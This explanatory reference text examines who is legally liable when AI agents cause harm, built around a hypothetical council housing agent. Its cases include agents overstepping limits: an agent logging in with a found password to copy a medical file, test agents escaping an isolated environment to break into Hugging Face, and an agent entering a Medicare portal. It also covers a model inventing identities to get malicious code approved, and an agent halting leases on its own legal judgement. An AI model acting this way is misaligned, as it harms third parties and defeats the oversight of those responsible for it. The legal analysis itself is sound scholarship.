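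Kolt doubts that these remedies would work on AI agents, which do not necessarily care about money, reputation or freedom. Developers could try to make an agent want money for itself, but Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, observes that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is supposed to solve. And when an AI agent does badly, the cause is often a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix.

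Supervision is difficult because AI agents can work very fast and do things nobody expects. If the software is better than people at finding flats, people may also be poor judges of its choices. The council could use a second AI system to check the first, but Kolt warns that the checker could have the same faults, and that relying on it may make people trust the whole arrangement too much. Kolt accepts, though, that software is in some ways easier to supervise than people, because it can log everything it does and researchers can run experiments on it that they could not run on an employee.

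Desai and Riedl think Kolt's doubts come from trying to manage software as if it were human. They would use agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to avoid them. An AI agent can usually buy something only through an interface the seller controls, and the seller will want proof of identity and payment. An agent that tries to spend more than its user's credit limit will fail. If it buys the wrong thing, the bank can often reverse the payment.

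This is a good reply for the rent limit. The council can set up the signing tool to reject any lease above £1,000, and then it doesn't matter whether penalties would deter the software. Ruth can ignore a rule, but the software can't sign a lease that the tool rejects. The reply is less convincing if the software looks for ways around the controls. In the cybersecurity test described earlier, Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code approved, so requiring proof of identity may not always be enough.

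Built-in limits also work only for requirements that someone has thought of and can express precisely. The council can easily block a rent of £1,100, but it would find it much harder to block every flat that is wrong for a particular tenant, such as one an hour from the hospital where she has dialysis three times a week. Ruth would know without being told that she had no authority to rent that flat.

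## Persons, legal actors and instruments: who answers for what an AI agent does

A rent limit doesn't stop the housing software from doing things nobody thought to forbid. Suppose it needs a doctor's letter about an applicant, Marta, and her clinic doesn't reply. The software finds a clinic password in an old email, logs in and copies her whole medical file, including a diagnosis she has told nobody about. Nobody at the council wanted this, and the supplier had never seen the software do anything like it. Marta wants to know who has to answer for it.

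That depends partly on the software's legal status. It could be an instrument, in which case its acts count as those of the people who use it or made it. It could be a legal actor, which has its own duties but is not a legal person. Or it could be a legal person, as the council is.

### Personhood in pieces

Legal personhood is easier to understand as a bundle of separable rights and duties than as a single status that an entity either has or lacks. An adult can own property, make contracts, sue, pay damages, stand trial, marry and vote. A newborn can do very few of these things. A company can do most of what an adult can do in business or in court, but it cannot marry or vote. Fourie adopts a description of personhood as a "formal and neutral legal device" for enabling something to act in law. A legislature could therefore give software a few of these rights and duties, or none of them.

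Fourie's typology sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. The distinction between moral and legal agency starts from Kant's view that law concerns how people's outward choices fit together, while morality also concerns why they make those choices. For example, a company that repays a loan only because it fears a lawsuit has done all the law requires. The three distinctions produce eight combinations, which Fourie classifies by how settled they are.

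| Combination | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult who breaks a promise | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal, collective, non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation that bears guilt for a past atrocity | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
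| Moral, collective, non-human | A company that deserves blame as a company | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal with standing in court, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system that deserves blame | Controversial |

A corporation is a legal agent by convention, while philosophers still argue about whether it can be morally responsible for anything. Courts let companies own factories and make them pay damages even though that question is unsettled, so the legal status of AI systems can also be decided without a theory of artificial moral agency.

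The corporation is a weaker precedent for granting AI systems personhood. People run a company, and if it commits fraud, a court can disqualify its directors or send them to prison. The housing software has nobody inside it whom a court could punish this way. Fourie therefore puts AI systems in a different row of the table from corporations, with animals, where there is much less legal experience to draw on.

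### The software as an instrument

The best argument for treating software as an instrument is that an instrument can't be blamed, so responsibility stays with the people who control it. Someone at the council chose to run the housing software and can switch it off, and someone at the supplier can change how it works. If they have to pay for the harm it does, they have a reason to prevent it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a Californian statute that supports this approach. Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by showing that the system acted autonomously.

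But calling the software an instrument leaves open whose instrument it is. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls the developers of AI agents "shadow principals", because they keep influencing agents that are supposed to serve someone else. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that developers fit none of agency law's categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users and third parties.

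Courts can sometimes allow claims against a supplier anyway. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 decision in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the vendor, not its software, so the claim did not require treating a program as a person.

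Blycha and colleagues think the larger problem is tracing responsibility. Existing technical standards can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose an architecture of their own, in which an independent register ties every AI system to at least one identified person or organisation, and a program checks legal terms before the system acts. This would spare Marta from having to find out who was behind the login, but it would not help much with agents that nobody registers.

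### Duties without personhood

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder who leaves most of a new company's work to AI agents. One agent collects data from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms of service. Another writes glowing forecasts for investors. If an employee had made up those forecasts, we could ask whether she had committed fraud, but the founder may not have known that anything was wrong with them. Kolt argues that whatever the agents' legal status, their conduct will either comply with the law or violate it, and that in this sense they are already subject to law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of advanced models, similarly refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime such as theft or extortion if a human had committed it.

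Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. According to The Regulatory Review, they want developers to build agents for high-stakes settings as "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse to break the law even when breaking it would help their principals. AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, so developers would not need to translate every statute into code. Future agents might also identify which laws apply, keep up with changes and ask for help with difficult cases.

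This is attractive in Marta's case because the software could have known that using someone else's password is generally illegal, even though the council's instructions did not mention passwords. Laws cover many situations that no council would think to put in a prompt. Laws made by a legitimate government, at least, also have a better claim to be obeyed than a developer's preferred values.

The main objection is that nobody can enforce such a duty against the software, which has no money to pay a fine. If the council or the supplier will pay in the end, the duty could simply be put on them. One reason to put it on the software is that this describes the conduct we want more precisely. Engineers can test whether a program enters systems without permission, whereas a duty to "take reasonable care in development" does not tell them exactly what to test for. But this only shows that the law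 is a good standard for design. A stronger reason for making the software itself owe the duty is that some rules make one party pay for another's wrong, and those rules apply only if someone or something else has done wrong.

When the law is unclear, a law-following agent also needs a way to raise its doubts without always acting on them. The council's policy gives points for time on the waiting list, and the software might conclude, perhaps correctly, that this unlawfully disadvantages people who have recently arrived in the city. If it then stopped signing leases, it would overrule elected councillors before any judge had considered the matter, and families would be left waiting for flats.

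A legal actor may also be a kind of legal person. Fourie counts anything that can hold either rights or duties as a legal person, so software with a single duty would be a very limited legal person. This disagreement seems mostly about terminology, because a legislature could impose the duty and withhold every right whether it called the software a legal actor or a legal person.

### The software as a person

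The most practical case for personhood is for giving software only a small part of the bundle. The housing software could hold a fund, carry insurance and be sued. Marta could then bring a claim without first finding out which of several companies had made the mistake. This would be especially useful if the company that launched an agent had dissolved and the agent was still running. Kolt expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, for instance to demand a refund from a company that sold them data and never delivered it. A fuller form of personhood would let them do this in their own names.

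Companies might use these new legal persons to avoid liability. A developer could put a risky agent into a legal person with hardly any money, so that victims would have to sue that person instead of the developer. Air Canada tried roughly this with its chatbot. People can already abuse companies in the same way, and legislators could require each new person to hold a minimum fund. But they could just as well require the council to insure its software, and then the insurer would pay Marta without anyone having to create a new legal person.

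If AI agents were legal persons, counting them would also be hard. A company has an entry in a register, but an engineer can copy an AI agent in seconds. If several hundred copies of an agent jointly broke into a company's computers, a court would have to decide whether it had several hundred defendants or one, and whether any of them still existed after the job ended. If each copy had its own fund, the money available to the victim would depend on how the engineers had divided the work.

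None of this depends on whether the software has a mind. If an AI system could suffer, that would be a separate argument for giving it rights, just as we give rights to newborns, who cannot owe duties in return. That argument would support rights without duties, the reverse of what O'Keefe and his coauthors propose.

### Two breaches in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI tools and data. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged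 Safety Failures* (2026).

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, making two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, is that OpenAI let agents access other people's systems without authorisation and misled the public about the safety of its testing. The second is that the unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

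Neither claim requires a theory of what the agents were. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta accused OpenAI of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product". Bonta thus treats the agents as things and blames the company for deciding to test them as it did. Fourie had noted that nobody had yet ascribed the actions in security incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic to a particular agent, whether a company or its developers. California has now ascribed the actions in the Hugging Face case to OpenAI.

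CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it would make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

California's investigation has led to a lawsuit, but no court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case in mid-November. Other states are still seeking an account of the same breach through a coalition of 15 states, described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

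In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI says this was unintentional and that it learned of the breach only in August. The company's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The government heard about the breach in September. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

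By late 2026 nobody had had to answer in court for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that federal police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation is poor evidence that there was no offence. Still, a prosecutor might well struggle, because computer crimes usually require that somebody knew the access was unauthorised.

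The government commissioned a rapid review, and in November it accepted all 18 recommendations. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) gives the review's subject as the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident, so the review was not a judgment on OpenAI's liability. The government had not published the full report when it announced its response.

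One recommendation was that agencies consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 has a similar offence for companies whose associates pay bribes. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the model to do what it did. Australia plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, but the offence is still only an option for agencies to consider.

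### A harm that nobody intended or foresaw

When an AI system causes a harm that no person intended or could have foreseen, there seems to be a responsibility gap, because it is unfair to blame the people involved and blaming the software achieves nothing.

A harm that no human directed leaves no gap in responsibility if somebody should have expected it and could have taken precautions. The Hugging Face breach could be such a case. In a blog post quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), OpenAI warned that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Both could be right, since a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody directed it.

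Blycha and colleagues argue that for someone to be liable, the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it comes about. They cite, among other cases, the House of Lords' 1963 decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. Workmen had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The workmen's employer was liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. Blycha and colleagues conclude that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. People who deploy agents ought to know about this risk, since there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions.

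This answer would exclude nothing if any description of the harm counted, since everyone can foresee that software might do something bad. The relevant kind of harm should be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. "Agents may use passwords they come across" is narrow enough, because the council could have kept passwords out of the software's reach.

Yao accepts that foreseeability in general terms can establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not show how to divide fault between several parties. That seems right, because the council, the supplier and the model's developer could all have foreseen that an agent might misuse a password, and each could say that one of the others was better placed to stop it.

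Some real gaps will probably remain, in which a company took every sensible precaution and its agent did something new and harmful. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in such a case, as with some accidents that involve no software. But the victim has still lost something, and the law can decide who bears the loss without deciding who is to blame.

### Rules that make someone pay

Employers have to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Under a similar rule for software, Marta would not have to show that anyone at the council had been careless. But this rule, called vicarious liability, requires a wrong by the employee, and an instrument cannot commit one. The proposal to give AI agents duties of their own would help here, because the software's breach of a duty could count as the required wrong.

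Vicarious liability also has an exception for what lawyers call a frolic. A driver who leaves her delivery route to buy a sandwich is probably still at work, but one who takes the van to the seaside for the weekend is not, and her employer doesn't have to pay for any accident she causes there. If logging in to the clinic counted as a frolic, the council could deny responsibility for it, much as a principal sometimes can when an agent acts without authority.

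Strict liability avoids this problem. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. We could similarly make whoever runs an AI agent pay for the harm it does. The council benefits from the software and can buy insurance, whereas Marta never chose to deal with it. A strict rule also gives the council a reason to take precautions that a court would never think to demand.

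Blycha and colleagues consider strict liability an open question, and warn that the scale of the liability would deter people from using AI agents unless there were a practical way to manage and insure it. Strict liability is partly meant to deter some uses, because a use may not be worth having if its benefits don't cover the harm it does. But the worry is reasonable where nobody yet has the data to price an insurance policy. Liability would be easier to insure if the strict rule applied only to certain harms, such as unauthorised access to computers, rather than to everything an agent might do.

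Product liability would let Marta claim directly against the manufacturer rather than the council. Maarten Herbosch, whose argument The Regulatory Review summarises, thinks tort law needs refinement here but no overhaul. He would treat flawed or substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle. He compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI system's error with problems that courts already handle in medical malpractice cases.

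The comparison with a cracked bottle works if the data fell short of what the developer intended to use. Otherwise it is strained, because every copy of a model comes from the same data, so there is no sound copy to compare with the faulty one. A complaint about all the copies is a complaint about the design, and in many American states the victim must then show that a reasonable alternative design was available. Marta could perhaps point to a design that asks an official before using any new password. European law may help her more. Blycha and colleagues note that the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that the fault developed later.

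The law could also judge conduct by an objective standard and ignore what the software believed or wanted. Yao proposes that developers owe a duty to build a "Reasonable Agent", which would check its planned actions against its constraints, be open about what it does and does not know, check with people as it works, and keep a log good enough for investigators. This resembles the Australian idea of reasonable steps but describes the steps in much more detail. Marta would still get no compensation if the software met the standard and copied her file anyway.

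### Plans that people make with software

More broadly, Yao proposes examining how a person and an AI agent planned together to find the point at which the agent left the plan. The proposal draws on Bratman's view that intentions commit us to plans, and on his later work about what makes an activity shared. When two people move a sofa together, each intends that they do it together, and each person's plan depends on the other's part. They adjust to each other, each keeps going as long as the other does, and both know all this. Yao thinks AI agents don't meet these conditions but imitate them well enough to create a "functional illusion" of cooperation, so people relax their supervision as they might with a competent colleague.

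The legal model is the tort law of concerted action, under which someone can be liable for a harm that another person directly causes. According to the American Law Institute's second *Restatement* of torts, she can be liable if she acts with the other person under a common plan, gives substantial help or encouragement to the other's breach of duty, or substantially helps the other cause a harmful result while breaching a duty of her own.

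Yao divides interactions by who controls the plan. If a person directs each step, the software is a pure tool and ordinary product rules apply. If a person sets the goal and the software chooses the means, the two plan together, and the nearest legal comparison is with an independent contractor. If the software recommends and the person carries out the recommendation, as when lawyers in New York filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up, professional malpractice law is a better guide. If the software changes its own subgoals without checking with anyone, it has drifted, and Yao turns to the rules about frolics and to strict product liability.

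In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people. For Yao, the question is whether the plan Heyneman shared with the agent ever included a large payment, or whether the agent chose that option without showing him. A court could look for the answer in the log without discovering what Heyneman privately intended or what went on inside the model.

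The analogy with concerted action is the framework's weak point. That body of law assumes another person who can do wrong, and Yao agrees that the software is not a partner in the full sense. Where the software drifts, the framework relies mostly on strict product liability, which could assign liability in the same way without Bratman's theory. The framework also adds little to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI built the agents, set the task and ran the test, leaving no separate user to share the fault.

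It is more useful when the parties are different, as they are for Marta. Suppose the log shows that the official told the software to get the missing evidence, that the council had given it access to years of old email, and that the software logged in to the clinic without asking anyone. The plan included chasing the evidence but not logging in to the clinic. The supplier would then bear much of the fault for software that didn't stop to ask, and the council some for leaving a password where the software could find it. Marta should not have to wait while they argue about their shares. A court could order the council to pay her in full and leave it to recover the supplier's part.

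## Describing an AI system by its dimensions of agency

Marta's lawyer and the council's lawyer could agree about everything the housing software did and still disagree about whether it is an agent. They might make more progress by asking how much it does unsupervised, what it can change and how far ahead it plans. Several authors recommend replacing the yes-or-no question for AI systems in general with an agency profile, which gives a system's level on each of several dimensions without adding the levels up.

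Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that yes-or-no theories of agency are not informative enough. If only human beings are agents, or if nearly every animal and AI system is one, the word "agent" can't help us describe how a cat differs from a chess program. A profile can record that the cat moves around the physical world and acquires new preferences during its life, while the chess program does neither. Dung also thinks the rival theories each capture part of agency. Dennett's followers are right that pursuing goals matters, and philosophers in Davidson's tradition are right that acting for reasons does too, but neither feature alone explains everything we use the concept for.

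Dung still holds that a system isn't an agent at all if it has no goals even in Dennett's thin sense. For example, a robot that chose its movements at random would start moving by itself and knock things over, but it wouldn't be an agent because it would have no goals. One system has more agency than another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each is higher than the other on some dimension, there is no answer to which has more agency.

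### Three lists of dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose profiles mainly to help regulators, while Chai and Railton propose them mainly to compare people, animals and machines. Their dimensions overlap with Dung's but don't match them one for one.

| Aspect of agency | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making |
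| Planning ahead | Planning | Part of goal complexity | Planning and self-monitoring |
| Working without outside direction | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Affecting the world | Efficacy | Efficacy | Discussed, but not on the list |
| Handling many kinds of task | Absent | Generality | Discussed, but not on the list |
| Representing the world and learning | Partly under autonomy and acting for reasons | Absent | Representation, learning |
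| Acting for reasons | Acting for reasons | Absent | Absent, though self-reflection is a mark of more sophisticated agents |

All three lists include goals, planning and autonomy, but they define autonomy differently. For Dung, a system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting by itself, and high autonomy if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. On this scale, ChatGPT has none, because it waits for a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 partial autonomy, because it works out its replies without step-by-step direction. The two scales also treat efficacy differently. For Dung, a language model without tools lacks even minimal efficacy, since a person has to act on the text, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count its influence on what people think and decide as efficacy. So a rating means little unless we know which scale it uses. For example,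 if the council abolished the official's veto, the software would gain autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but efficacy on Dung's, because Dung's highest level of efficacy requires acting without human monitoring.

Each list also has gaps. Dung's omits generality, so software that only rents out flats could have the same profile as software that also runs the council's car parks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave out acting for reasons, because their account doesn't require mental states like ours. The seven capacities in Chai and Railton's paper don't distinguish a system confined to a simulation from one that controls a power grid, although Chai and Railton discuss this difference elsewhere in the paper.

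None of the lists covers whether a system maintains itself, which enactivists consider essential to agency. This condition is easy to lose when turning a theory into a scale. For example, *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) bases its eight-dimension typology partly on the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. But it uses "normativity" to mean that specific goals guide a system's behaviour, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require the norms to come from the system's own conditions of survival. An enactivist could therefore accept every rating in a profile and still deny that the system is an agent.

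There is also no obvious place to stop adding dimensions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, include learning and "temporal coherence", meaning consistency of memory, context and intent over time. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy itself has several dimensions, so a single scale for it simplifies too much. Dung proposes choosing dimensions for their usefulness. That seems sensible, but it makes the right list depend on its purpose. The council needs to know what its software can change, while someone who wonders whether the software has interests that matter morally might care more about whether it can reflect on its goals.

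### Levels, and some early profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide each dimension into six levels. They adapted their autonomy scale from one engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change and where it acts, which may be in a simulation, through people who carry out its suggestions, or directly in the physical world.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
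|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone, the rest under direct oversight | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Minor impact through people, or intermediate in a simulation | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
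| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs input on critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate through people, or comprehensive in a simulation | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Several domains that call for different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive through people | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thought |
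| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every cognitive task people can do |

They used these levels in 2025 to profile four systems, which are now mostly of historical interest.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
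| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chose its own moves, but people started and ended its games, and it could affect nothing beyond the board. Claude scored higher than ChatGPT mainly because it could operate a computer and carry out longer sequences of steps. By Dung's rule, Claude with tools had more agency than ChatGPT or AlphaGo, and the car had more agency than AlphaGo. But neither Claude nor the car had more agency than the other, because the car scored higher on autonomy and efficacy while Claude scored higher on generality.

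Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile can change when someone gives the same model new tools or a memory, or uses it in a different setting. A developer's description of a model is therefore not enough to profile the systems people build with it.

Much can remain unknown about a 2026 system, as with Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that tried to trick a software maintainer in a British cybersecurity test. Fourie's account of the steps it took towards its assigned goal suggests a goal complexity of at least GC.3, and probably GC.4, though one episode doesn't show that it could plan like this reliably. It also chose these steps itself, which points to an autonomy of at least A.3. To rate its autonomy higher, we would need to know who was watching and what they could have stopped. Its efficacy depends on whether the maintainer was a real person, which is unclear from the account.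 Its generality is also unknown, since a test in one field provides little evidence about others. These ratings would apply only to the test. Chai and Railton reported in July 2026 that only approved organisations had access to Mythos 5, and each of them might connect it to different tools.

### Why totals mislead

The sum of a system's levels may be a poor guide to whether it needs regulating. Suppose a games company has a program that plays several similar strategy games against itself day and night, unsupervised. It has full autonomy (A.5), but it can only make moves inside the games (E.1). It has to balance building, defending and attacking (GC.4), and it handles a group of closely related games (G.2), which brings its total to 12.

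The housing agent lets flats by itself unless the official steps in (A.4). It can sign leases, which gives it roughly the same efficacy as Claude with its tools (E.3). It breaks its job into subgoals, such as getting a doctor's letter (GC.3), and its tasks are closely related (G.2). Its total is also 12.

If the game program makes a terrible move, it loses a game and someone can restart it, so the company mainly needs to make sure the program can't reach anything outside the games. A terrible choice by the housing agent may give a lease to the wrong tenant and leave a family in one room for another winter. The council therefore needs checks before the agent signs, a record of its reasons for each ranking, and a way for applicants to appeal.

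The numbers only rank the levels within each dimension. Nothing suggests that the step from A.3 to A.4 is as large as the one from E.3 to E.4, or that a higher level on one dimension makes up for a lower level on the other. Different kinds of systems can also get the same efficacy rating. A program with complete control over a simulated world would get E.3, just like the housing agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the matrix behind these ratings is only a starting point, and users may need to change its weights or add the speed, scale and reversibility of actions.

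Reversibility matters a great deal to the council. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and the cost of reversing it, not on who approved it. If the official approved every lease, the software would be less autonomous, but it would be just as hard to move a family out again. A week's delay before each lease took effect would help more, and so would slowing the software down, because a veto is little use if forty families have their keys before the official can step in. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), which applies Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions to agents in government, quotes a warning that such systems can take several consequential actions "before a human notices".

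Profiles also let experimenters change one dimension of agency at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied an AI system's autonomy and held its efficacy, goal complexity and generality constant. A single score for agency would not have shown which dimension had changed.

### Measuring each dimension

A profile is only as good as its ratings, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit that measuring the dimensions will take much more work.

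One could describe a system's autonomy by what it leaves for people to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts a scale by Feng and colleagues, in which the user's role runs from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. But a person's role on paper may differ from her role in practice. The housing official can stop any lease but never does, and a count of her interventions would be zero whether the software made no mistakes or she had stopped looking. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) suggests rating what an organisation allows an agent to do separately from what the agent is able to do, and never allowing more than the organisation is prepared to answer for. The council could test the software's ability by running it on last year's applications without help, but it would still have to decide how much to let the software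 do, because no test can settle that.

As a measure of efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention "empowerment", which is how far an agent's choice of actions could change what it later observes. An agent that can only watch has an empowerment of about zero. The measure counts only effects that the agent can later observe. If the housing agent never hears from the families it turns down, what happens to them won't affect its empowerment.

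Tests of skill don't measure impact either. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point each time it uses the best tool, subtracts half a point when it overlooks a better one and 1 point for misuse, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. An agent that used the best tool seven times, overlooked a better one twice and misused a tool once in ten opportunities would score (7 − 1 − 1) / 10, or 0.5. The score would be the same whether the misuse was a clumsy search or a lease for the wrong family.

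Goal-directedness already has formal measures, such as the one by MacDermott and colleagues. Dung would also distinguish a system that works out which outcomes are worth having from one that repeats actions that have been rewarded before. Psychologists test animals for this difference by making a reward unattractive. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food that later makes it ill, they check whether it stops pressing immediately or continues out of habit. The council could similarly tell its software that a popular block is full of asbestos, and see whether it immediately stops letting flats there.

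Acting for reasons is harder to test. Dung suggests combining tests of whether a system can assess its own thinking with methods for examining its internal states. A system's statements about its reasons would be weak evidence by themselves, because the preferences models report seem to do little to motivate their behavior.

Measuring generality requires tasks from many fields, but Chai and Railton note that benchmarks for open-ended situations are scarce and often controversial. They add that several agents working together can produce effects that don't appear when researchers test each one alone.

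### Task horizons

The best-known measure in this area comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, and is based on how long tasks take people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using this kind of measure for goal complexity, assuming that tasks that take people longer usually need longer plans.

METR has people do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the length of the task in human time. In simple form, the curve is

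P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A model's time horizon measures how much human labour it can replace with a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) warned in January that this is not how long the model can work independently. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so using the horizon to measure autonomy is a mistake.

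The time horizon is also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A week later METR released a version with more tasks and revised its estimates for many models. In March 2026 METR said it still had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so it has little data for estimating the horizon of a model that can do nearly all of them. The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

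METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that horizons probably differ enormously between kinds of work. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer in her first week. An experienced letting officer might need ten minutes for a case that would take a newcomer all morning.

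The horizon has two further weaknesses for the council. A task can take a long time without needing much planning, like copying 300 addresses into a spreadsheet. A success rate of 50%, or even 80%, is also far too low for signing leases. The council would learn more from the software's error rate on past council cases, including rare ones such as an applicant who is fleeing violence and can't give a current address.

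### From dimensions to legal questions

Fourie objects that a profile shows how developed a system's various capacities are, but not which type of agency it has, moral or legal. The housing software could not owe Marta anything, no matter how well it could plan. A profile can still help lawyers find the facts they need. The table below is this reference's own synthesis and does not appear in any of the three proposals.

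| Dimension | Legal question it bears on | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Right of control: who was entitled to direct or stop the system? | The less direction a system needs, the more depends on whether someone kept the power to intervene |
| Planning and goal complexity | Foreseeability: should someone have expected this kind of harm? | A system that chooses its own steps may reach its goal in a way nobody considered |
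| Efficacy | Scale of harm: how much damage could it do, and who can insure against it? | Tools and permissions set much of the limit on direct damage |
| Generality | Scope: which sets of rules apply? | A system that does many jobs may fall under housing, privacy and employment law at once |
| Acting for reasons | State of mind: can a rule that requires knowledge or intention apply? | Such rules assume something that can know or intend |

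These connections are loose. Someone may still have a right to control a highly autonomous system, as the council keeps its right to stop the software while the official is on holiday. Planning makes the exact route to a harm harder to predict, but it may be enough that someone could foresee the kind of harm, as in the case of the boy and the lamp. A system with low efficacy may still cause serious harm, since, as Dung notes, a system that relies on people to act might deceive them.

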